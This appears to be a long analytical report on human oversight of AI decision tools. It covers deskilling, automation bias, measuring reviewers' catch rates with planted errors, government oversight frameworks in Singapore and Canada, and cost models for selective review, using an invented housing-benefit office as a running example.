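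Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That is closer to reduced checking than to lost skill. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call "skill reallocation". They suggest that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as examining the whole surface of the colon. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if an organisation fails to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as "hypothesis-generating".

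The main follow-up so far found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian endoscopists performed before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

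| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced endoscopists did better with AI, but neither group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in design might explain why the Polish result was different. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. A decline that occurs only while people keep switching may disappear once they stop switching. If so, the decline was probably due to a habit of attention rather than a loss of skill.

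The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill, though. For experienced endoscopists, its confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. AI also had no measurable effect on these endoscopists while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The phases took place in a fixed order, and less experienced endoscopists reached the last one about two years after they began, on average. Ordinary learning in that time could have hidden some deskilling.

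The same problem affects *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at one Japanese centre that compared 4,712 matched patients. Endoscopists' detection rates without AI did not decline after the centre installed AI in half of its rooms. *Reply to Henry and East*, a later response to critics, says that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and methods to allow definite conclusions.

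Evidence from Montreal suggests that attention can fade much faster than skill. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies by their position in the endoscopist's day. With AI, the detection rate was 49.9% in the first three procedures and 39.9% in later ones. Without AI, it stayed at about 40% all day. Doctors don't lose a skill during the day and recover it overnight, so they more likely became less responsive to the alerts. Ordinary tiredness would probably have lowered the unassisted rate too.

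There is reasonable evidence that working with AI can change how carefully people look, but much weaker evidence that it permanently reduces experienced people's ability to spot problems. The narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. Even less is known about beginners. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pooled five randomised trials, names the effect of AI-assisted training on later unaided performance as the priority for future research.

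### When reliance falls

People can also come to rely on a tool less. In 2011, Kentucky passed a law that made a risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* used data on more than a million criminal cases to study the law's effects. At first, judges changed how they set bail, but the changes "eroded over time as judges returned to their previous habits".

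According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, and more than half of that effect had disappeared by the start of 2016. (The overall increase in releases was small, presumably because many of these people would otherwise have paid bail and gone home.)

This doesn't mean that the judges ignored the tool at first. Albright studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, using a change to the tool's recommendations that left its predictions the same, and found that the recommendations themselves affected judges' decisions. But a measurement of the tool's influence in its first year, though accurate then, would have been badly wrong five years later.

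American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* argues that the judges went back to their earlier habits because of the political pressure of having to win or keep their posts. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face public criticism, but nobody can show that a detained person would have committed no crime. Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased along with releases, so judges may also have been reacting to real failures.

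Whether reliance grows or shrinks may depend largely on which mistakes people hear about. Kentucky judges probably heard more about the tool's mistaken releases than about its successes, and came to rely on it less. In the housing office, someone wrongly refused may not appeal, and a wrongful approval may never be discovered. If caseworkers rarely learn that a recommendation was wrong, they have little reason to become more careful. That would make reliance more likely to grow, but this is a guess that each organisation would need to test on its own staff.

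### Measurements that separate the changes

Override rates, switch rates and review times can't separate better tools from worse checking, however long an organisation collects them. It also needs to know how often the tool is wrong and how well its staff do without it:

| Measured repeatedly | Better tool | Less checking | Lost skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's error rate | Falls | Steady | Steady |
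| Time spent and documents opened | May fall | Falls | May be steady |
| Staff accuracy without the tool | Steady | Steady | Falls |
| Share of tool errors that staff catch | Steady | Falls | Falls |

The housing office could use the same files to measure the tool's error rate and caseworkers' unaided accuracy. Each quarter, it would hide the tool's recommendation from caseworkers in 400 randomly chosen applications. Experienced colleagues would then establish the right answer, using employers' records where possible, and compare it with the caseworker's decision and the tool's recommendation. This follows van de Sande and colleagues' advice to audit performance with and without AI separately.

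A fall in the caseworkers' accuracy from 90% to 85% would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. To detect a fall in the tool's error rate from 4% to 2%, the office would have to combine two quarters of data on each side of the comparison. With 20 caseworkers, each would decide only 20 of these files, far too few to judge anyone individually.

Caseworkers may try harder on these files because they know they don't have the tool's help. That makes the files a better measure of skill. If caseworkers do well on these files but miss the tool's errors in everyday work, they still have the skill but aren't using it. If they do badly even when they try, more time per file won't be enough, and they probably need practice or training.

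Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring checking itself by whether reviewers still spend longer on more complex work and still ask for more information when the stakes rise. These measures seem better than average review time. A caseworker who has learned to handle simple applications quickly but still spends 15 minutes on a self-employed applicant is probably allocating attention well, while one who spends two minutes on both probably isn't. Neither measure has a known threshold.

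The office should follow the same caseworkers over time and report new ones separately. Otherwise, many cautious beginners joining at once could hide growing reliance among everyone else, as might have happened with Claude Code's users. New caseworkers have no earlier unaided performance to compare against, so the office could have some of them learn the job without the tool for their first few months. A year later, it could compare their accuracy on unaided files with that of colleagues who had the tool from the start.

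Even repeated measurements can't show that the tool caused a change, since the workload or the mix of applicants may have changed at the same time, as in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, which would address this. In the housing office, half of the caseworkers could use the tool for three months while the other half worked without it, and then the groups would swap. Any change in workload would affect both groups. The office should test unaided accuracy at the start and end of each period without the tool. If caseworkers who have just given up the tool do badly in the first week but normally by the third, they had fallen out of the habit of looking. If they are still doing badly after three months, they have probably lost the skill.

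## How often do human reviewers catch AI errors?

The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers detect and correct. In experiments with professionals, it has ranged from about 20% to 65%, depending on the task and how convincing the wrong answer looked. An organisation can't assume these figures apply to its own staff, but it can measure their catch rate by inserting errors and counting how many they catch.

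### What a reviewer needs

To catch a wrong recommendation, a caseworker in the invented housing-benefit office needs:

- time to look at the case;
- information that doesn't come from the tool;
- the competence to interpret that information;
- the authority to change the decision;
- no reason to fear the consequences of disagreeing.

Organisations often take these conditions for granted. The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, which fall into three groups:

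- **The technology.** The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- **People and technology together.** Automation doesn't affect human judgement. A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it. That person has real authority, and a workable way to override the system. People and machines do better together. Explanations improve oversight. Oversight can make up for a system's flaws.
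- **People.** Reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and intend to reduce harm.

Lack of time is probably the easiest problem to spot. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The experts often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

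More time helps only if reviewers look for evidence that could reveal the mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A caseworker's confidence may therefore be weak evidence that the check was good enough.

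An AI system's own account of its work is a poor substitute for independent evidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when an agent showed them a long list of its steps. Short explanations can mislead too. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

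Reviewers can also have the right information but no power to use it. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group couldn't change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Even people with the authority to override an AI system may not use it against their employer's interests. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from one that wasn't. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. In the housing office, a manager who praises fast decisions could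 similarly discourage overrides without forbidding them.

### When professionals get wrong advice

The mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites as an example of automation bias produced some of the lowest catch rates. The radiologists assigned each mammogram to a category after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

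| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that the AI had labelled wrongly. The AI may not have caused all of those mistakes, since some mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway.

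Reviewers catch more AI errors if they already have the right answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 46 physicians' answers with and without a language model's help. When a physician was right alone and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in about 65% of cases. The rate was 92% when the model gave no supporting citation and 35% when it gave one. Citations also made physicians more willing to accept correct advice, so removing them would make physicians less likely to benefit from the model when it is right. Although physicians missed many of the model's errors, it raised their overall accuracy from 71% to 83%, and helpful changes to their answers outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one.

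AI errors can mislead even trained reviewers. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and about 70% did. Researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one group, and that group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

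Reviewers also catch large errors more often than small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They disagreed with 29% of ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. These figures measure disagreement with the AI, not corrected decisions, and the experts rarely revised their own ratings.

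These experiments may not predict what happens at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most empirical research on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. A radiologist who knows that no patient is waiting may be less careful. But an AI product that was wrong in 12 out of 40 cases should have made reviewers more suspicious than one that is wrong once a week.

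### Planting errors safely

A planted-error test measures the catch rate during ordinary work. Airports already do something similar in baggage screening with Threat Image Projection, software that adds realistic images of fictional threats to X-rays at unpredictable times. Screeners immediately learn whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends the method mainly because it keeps people attentive, but an airport can also use the results to calculate a catch rate.

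A missed image is harmless because there is no real weapon in the bag. A wrong recommendation to refuse housing benefit could hurt someone if a caseworker missed it and the decision went out. The safest approach is to use copies of closed cases, so that no real applicant depends on the result:

1. Two experienced caseworkers agree on the right answer for each closed case, and the office changes the names, addresses and dates.
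2. The office attaches a wrong recommendation, with the kind of reason that the tool normally gives.
3. It adds these files to the ordinary queue at random times, along with some test files that have correct recommendations.
4. The software blocks all letters and payments for the test files. It also keeps them out of the fraud unit's lists, the tool's training data and the ordinary override statistics.
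5. Caseworkers find out the result as soon as they sign.

The fourth step will fail if another system copies the case files without anyone noticing, as the fraud unit's nightly job did. Before that step, the office should send through a few harmless test files and check where they end up.

Managers should tell caseworkers that they will run tests, without saying which files are involved. They should also promise not to discipline anyone over the results. Caseworkers who fear punishment for missing a planted error may start rejecting correct recommendations to be safe.

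Some offices can't make convincing copies of cases, for instance because caseworkers need to phone the applicant. They could plant errors in live cases instead, but only if someone who knows the right answer holds each decision and corrects it before it takes effect. They should exclude urgent cases, since even a short delay could do harm.

### Working out the catch rate

Suppose the caseworkers catch 60 of 200 planted errors, a catch rate of 30%. The standard error is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200, or about 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 36%.

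This calculation assumes that each file is an independent test. But if some caseworkers are much more careful than others, the office learns less from ten files reviewed by one person than from ten files reviewed by ten people. If 20 caseworkers review ten planted errors each, a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same caseworker would widen the interval to about 21% to 39%.

The average can also hide which kinds of error caseworkers catch. Suppose the planted errors were 100 wrongful refusals and 100 wrongful approvals, and caseworkers caught 40 of the refusals but only 20 of the approvals. They would be catching the more harmful error twice as often. If the numbers were reversed, the overall rate would still be 30%, but caseworkers would miss 80 wrongful refusals instead of 60, putting more people at risk of losing their homes.

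If the tool makes 400 wrong recommendations a month and caseworkers catch real errors at the same rate, they correct 120 and miss 280. With the narrower interval, they would miss about 255 to 305.

The office could avoid planting errors by rechecking ordinary decisions, but this would take much longer. At an error rate of 4%, it would need to recheck about 5,000 files to find 200 real errors. That would take over 800 hours at ten minutes a file, compared with about 33 hours for caseworkers to review 200 planted errors. Rechecking 500 files would find only about 20 real errors, so the estimated catch rate would have a margin of error of 20 percentage points.

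### Are planted errors like real ones?

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Test designers can only plant mistakes they know how to recognise. If the tool and the caseworkers both misunderstand the rules on self-employed income, the designers may share the misunderstanding and never test for it. Test files must also contain enough evidence to establish the right answer, while some real errors leave no trace in the file.

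Testing can also make caseworkers more alert. Planting 200 errors in a month's 10,000 files raises the share of wrong recommendations from 4% to almost 6%, and the caseworkers know that someone may be testing them. If they become more alert, the office measures how well they review during a test rather than how well they reviewed before it. Regular testing might make this effect useful by keeping them alert, as in baggage screening.

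But planted errors can also be harder to catch than real ones. A real mistake may come with other signs of trouble, such as a garbled summary or the wrong applicant's name. The tool may also repeat it in dozens of files, so caseworkers learn to look for it. Caseworkers get neither kind of help with a carefully written planted error that appears only once.

The mix of errors can change the measured catch rate as much as the reviewers' skill. In the teaching-video experiment, the rate would have been 29% if every planted error had been small and 55% if every one had been large. The housing office could plant copies of real mistakes found through appeals and audits, in the proportions in which they occur. That sample would still contain too few of the errors that nobody notices. Rechecking a small number of ordinary decisions would help show which errors are missing, even if it couldn't give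 a precise catch rate.

### Does review improve decisions overall?

Caseworkers could achieve a perfect catch rate by rejecting every recommendation, so the office also needs to know how often they reject correct ones. Suppose they catch 30% of the 400 errors but also reject 2% of the 9,600 correct recommendations. They put 120 decisions right and make 192 wrong, so 472 wrong decisions go out. Without any review, there would have been 400. To reduce the total, caseworkers would have to reject fewer than 1.25% of the correct recommendations. (The office might still prefer the 472 if review prevented wrongful refusals and mostly added wrongful approvals.)

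*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone.

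When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. In one set of experiments, an AI system was right 73% of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judged 55% of the reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. With birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

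Most of that research predates current language models, and according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall loss or gain. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. People again did better with AI than alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

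AI agents selected those papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments also varied so much that the average can't predict the result in a particular office. Still, the finding raises a concern about oversight, because organisations often adopt a tool when it outperforms their staff. Dividing the work might help, since combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although other differences between the experiments could explain this.

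### Must an organisation prove that oversight works?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. He examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and material on two controversial risk assessment tools. He says the policies assume that people can oversee algorithms, while most of the evidence suggests that they can't do so reliably. The requirement then leaves the harm in place but reassures officials and the public that a flawed algorithm is safe to use. Green thinks officials should improve an algorithm or stop using it if they trust it only on the condition that staff frequently override it.

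Green finds a contradiction in *Loomis*, the Wisconsin case about COMPAS scores in sentencing. The court wanted the scores to improve sentences but upheld Loomis's sentence because the score hadn't changed it. Green argues that if a score isn't allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to show it to a judge.

Green also argues that oversight moves the blame from the leaders who chose a system to the person who operates it. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, who could have been more careful but hadn't decided to buy the system. The chief said that facial recognition hadn't failed, although, according to Green, he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

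Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions. An agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable and the algorithm trustworthy. It would then test whether people can oversee the algorithm, initially with members of the public in a laboratory and later with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would review the evidence and decide whether to approve the algorithm. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process that requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

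Green's claim that people can't provide effective oversight seems too strong. He acknowledges an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also leaves open how far better design could help. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, offers some encouragement. In it, 72 physicians assessed six cases, and ChatGPT's recommendation contained a serious error in three of them. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which averaged the judgements of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings would be less useful for errors that all the models share.

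An organisation can redesign its review process and test whether the new version works better. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether oversight meets the EU AI Act's requirements. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether overseers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. An empirical test would have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

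The housing office could pass the checklist while its caseworkers missed 70% of the planted errors. Empirical tests can reveal such failures, but they need specialist skills, and the results may not apply to a different task or group of staff. It is also unclear how often to repeat them after software updates or staff changes. Langer and colleagues worry about the burden on small businesses, and suggest adding an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. The housing office would not be tested under that approach, because its checklist results look clear. For decisions as serious as refusing housing benefit, it would be safer to run the test regardless of the checklist results.

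No accepted standard sets a minimum catch rate. The AI Act requires oversight "commensurate with the risks" but gives no number, and the EDPS says that common measures are urgently needed. A 30% catch rate doesn't necessarily rule out the housing tool. If caseworkers working alone would make 1,000 wrong decisions a month, a tool that makes 400 errors could be an improvement even with weak review. But the office would then have to defend the tool based on the tool's accuracy, because it couldn't claim that caseworkers catch most of the errors.

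A test before deployment, as Green proposes, would stop an office from relying on oversight that has never worked. But the reviewers would know they were in an experiment, and they would not yet have had time to become less attentive or lose skill. Planting errors in their ordinary work a year later can show whether the result still holds.

Some of Green's objections would remain even if reviewers caught every error. Suppose the housing office used an accurate tool to predict which tenants would complain least if it delayed their payments. If caseworkers corrected every wrong prediction, the office would still be treating people unfairly. Better oversight might even make the practice harder to challenge, because the office could point to its high catch rate.

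## How is a proportionate oversight model chosen?

An oversight model specifies who reviews an AI system's outputs, when, how thoroughly and with what power to change them. Organisations often choose a model by its label. Kandikatla and Radeljić, for instance, recommend a human on the loop for low-risk systems and a human in the loop for riskier ones. They also describe a "human in command", who keeps ultimate authority even when a system runs by itself. These labels leave most of the arrangement open. If the invented housing-benefit office puts a human in the loop, someone has to approve each decision, but that person could spend anywhere from ten seconds to ten minutes on a file.

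The office really has five choices to make:

| Choice | Light version | Demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | A random sample | Every file |
| Timing | After the decision takes effect | Before the letter goes out |
| Depth | Check the rent figure | Read the file and phone the employer |
| Independence | The caseworker who handles the application | A colleague who hasn't seen the recommendation |
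| Power | Report a problem | Reverse the decision or stop the tool |

Some of these compete for the same staff time. With 333 hours a month, caseworkers could read 2,000 files for ten minutes each or 400 files for 50 minutes each. Reading 400 files is better only if the extra time helps caseworkers catch at least five times the share of errors, which is impossible if they already catch more than 20% in ten minutes.

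When a person should check a decision depends mostly on whether the office can repair a mistake. The office can top up an underpayment next month, so a later check may be good enough, but it can't give someone back a lost home. The reviewer's power to correct decisions matters most when mistakes repeat. If a tool misreads the same payslip format in 300 files, a caseworker who can reverse only one decision at a time can't deal with the problem well.

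### Which parts of the work does the tool do?

Oversight also has to fit the part of the work the tool has taken over. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

For the decision stage, they used a ten-point scale. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6, it acts unless a person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person. The housing office is at level 5 because nothing goes out unsigned. Releasing recommendations automatically unless a caseworker objected in time would move the office up only one level, but it would change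 the caseworker's role from human in the loop to human on the loop.

Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to start with how automation would affect its users, including their workload, awareness of the situation and skills. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious a mistake would be. For risky decisions, Parasuraman and his co-authors were more willing to automate the gathering and analysis of information than the choice itself.

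That advice seems right, but gathering information can also determine the result. The housing tool extracts income figures from payslips, compares them with the rules and recommends a decision. If it reads a monthly wage as a weekly one, a caseworker who checks only the calculation will find no error and agree with a wrongful refusal. Comparing the extracted figure with the payslip takes a minute and would reveal the mistake. The office might therefore benefit more from briefly checking the extracted figures than from examining the tool's reasoning at length.

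### Singapore's matrix and Canada's impact levels

Governments have published schemes for choosing the level of human involvement. One is the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, voluntary guidance from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), whose current edition was issued in 2020. An organisation rates how likely its decision is to harm someone and how severe that harm would be. It then chooses a human in the loop, a human "over the loop" (the PDPC's usual term for on the loop) or a human out of the loop, meaning that nobody oversees individual decisions.

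In the PDPC's worked example, an online shop recommends food products. A bad recommendation does little harm because customers decide for themselves what to buy, so the shop can leave humans out of the loop. The PDPC doesn't prescribe an approach for each combination of probability and severity of harm. It suggests also considering whether people can reverse the harm or get redress, and whether human involvement is feasible.

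Feasibility is a risky factor to include. Grab, a ride-hailing company, told the PDPC that it makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute, far too many for people to review, and that a poor allocation rarely endangers anyone. The second reason justifies leaving humans out. The first only shows that human review is impossible, which for a dangerous system would be a reason not to use it. (The PDPC does advise that safety-critical systems should let a person take control or else shut down safely.)

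Canada's scheme is more detailed, and federal departments must follow it when a system makes or supports administrative decisions. Under the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The percentage of points scored determines which of four levels the system falls into, from Level I for little or no impact to Level IV for the most impact. Each level covers a quarter of the scale.

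The level determines what people must do. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, systems at Levels I and II could make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people had to intervene at specific points and a human had to make the final decision. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*). Before that, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed wording that kept the division between Levels II and III. It added that people would take part in quality assurance and could override the system at the lower levels, and would review its recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness at the higher levels.

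Canada also treats independence as a separate requirement. Systems at Level II and above must undergo peer review by qualified experts, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The 2023 directive required at least one expert at Levels II and III and two at Level IV. These experts examine the system as a whole, so they might notice a pattern of errors that a caseworker handling one file at a time would miss.

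Neither scheme requires anyone to measure influence, and neither rates it separately, though the FDA's draft framework does rate it separately. In Singapore, an organisation could include influence in the probability of harm. If the housing tool is wrong in 5% of cases and caseworkers catch 30% of the errors, about 3.5% of applicants get a wrong decision because of the tool. But the PDPC doesn't ask for this calculation. IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, comes closer in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends regular audits of whether human oversight of AI agents still works. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May update added case studies, including on automation bias.

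Canadian departments cannot avoid the scheme by describing a tool as advisory. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. Departments should also gather information on how the system will "assist or replace the judgment of a human decision maker", but this describes only the planned use. The section of the questionnaire about the decision itself is worth only 8 of the 169 points. Questions about data are worth 55, slightly more than those about the impact on people.

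Two of the scoring rules could also produce too little oversight. The government tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, which rewards them for not finding out. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation can also deduct 15% from its risk score. If the housing tool scored 95 points (56%, Level III), the deduction would reduce this to about 81 points (48%, Level II), and a human would no longer have to make the final decision. The office could earn many of the mitigation points for consultation, data quality and privacy, none of which would help a caseworker catch a wrongful refusal.

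The 2024 proposal would have required departments to document human overrides and use them to identify problems. Those records would be useful, but override counts alone wouldn't show how much a system influences decisions.

### What review costs and what it prevents

A level or a label doesn't tell an office how many files to read. For that, it can compare the cost of reviews with the cost of the errors they prevent:

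- Net gain = (errors caught − correct recommendations overturned) × cost of an error − number of reviews × cost of a review

Suppose 500 of the housing tool's 10,000 monthly recommendations are wrong. Caseworkers who review everything catch 30% of these errors, the rate the office found by planting errors, and so overturn 150. They also overturn 50 correct recommendations. An error costs €500 on average, and a review costs €6 for about ten minutes of a caseworker's time. The table compares reviewing everything with reviewing only the tool's 2,000 least certain recommendations, which include 300 of the errors. It assumes that caseworkers are equally good at both.

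| | Review everything | Review the 2,000 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations among them | 500 | 300 |
| Errors caught | 150 | 90 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 50 | about 9 |
| Value of errors avoided, after subtracting new ones | €50,000 | about €40,500 |
| Cost of reviews | €60,000 | €12,000 |
| Gain or loss compared with no review | −€10,000 | about +€28,500 |

Full review costs €10,000 a month more than no review. To break even, caseworkers would have to catch 170 errors, a catch rate of 34%. Those errors would be worth €85,000, enough to cover €60,000 for the caseworkers' time and €25,000 for the 50 mistakes they introduce.

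The office can't be sure that it is below that rate. Its planted-error test gave a catch rate between 24% and 36%, so the result of full review could range from a €25,000 loss to a €5,000 gain. Over the same range, selective review gains between €19,500 and €37,500. It is also less sensitive to the cost of an error, since it breaks even at about €150 per error, while full review needs at least €600.

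Selective review does better because it concentrates on files where the tool is more often wrong. With these figures, reviewing a group of files is worthwhile if the tool is wrong in more than about 5.7% of them. The error rate across all files is 5%, slightly too low to justify reviewing every file, but it is 15% among the 2,000 least certain files and 2.5% among the other 8,000.

This works only if the tool's certainty scores tend to be lower when it is wrong. If the scores were unrelated to its errors, the 2,000 files would contain only about 100 errors, and reviewing those files would lose about €2,000. In one of Kandikatla and Radeljić's examples, an AI system processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and refers the ones it can't handle to a person. This protects patients from mistakes in the reports it refers, but not from mistakes it makes with high certainty.

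The office therefore needs to check some of the files it would otherwise not review. If the error rate is 2.5%, a random audit of 400 of the 8,000 unreviewed cases would find about ten errors and estimate the rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. But the auditors must read more carefully than caseworkers normally do. If they caught only 30% of the errors, they would find about three and conclude that the error rate was below 1%. Suppose a careful audit costs €30 a file, or €12,000 in all. Correcting the ten errors would recover about €5,000, so selective review with an audit would still gain over €20,000 a month.

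The cheapest arrangement may not be the safest legally. The UK regulator's draft guidance does not count spot checks as meaningful human involvement, so a British office would have to treat the 8,000 unread decisions as solely automated.

### When an AI score decides how many radiologists look

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a similar idea in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. From April 2021 to December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans.

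Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The reading totals come from an earlier report of the same trial.

| | Standard double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
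| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the rate of interval cancers is a better test of whether reducing the readings was safe. That rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial met its aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it didn't show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers.

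These results are good evidence that an organisation can vary the depth of review by AI score without making screening less safe. However, radiologists in the AI group also had the system's marks, which could have made up for the loss of a second reader. An office that used a score only to decide which files to read wouldn't have that benefit.

At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial doesn't support leaving 8,000 files unread. A closer equivalent in the housing office would be one caseworker for most files and two for the least certain. The trial also covered only one AI system in one part of Sweden. Its researchers could count interval cancers during two years of medical follow-up, whereas someone who is wrongly refused housing benefit may never come back. The office would have to rely on the random audit to find those errors.

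### What the sum leaves out

The most obvious problem with the office's calculation is that its €500 average treats all errors as equally serious. Suppose the tool recommends 2,000 refusals and 8,000 approvals a month and is wrong in 5% of each. The 100 wrongful refusals cost €2,100 each on average, because some lead to rent arrears or eviction, and the 400 wrongful approvals cost €100 each on average. The average across all 500 errors is still €500.

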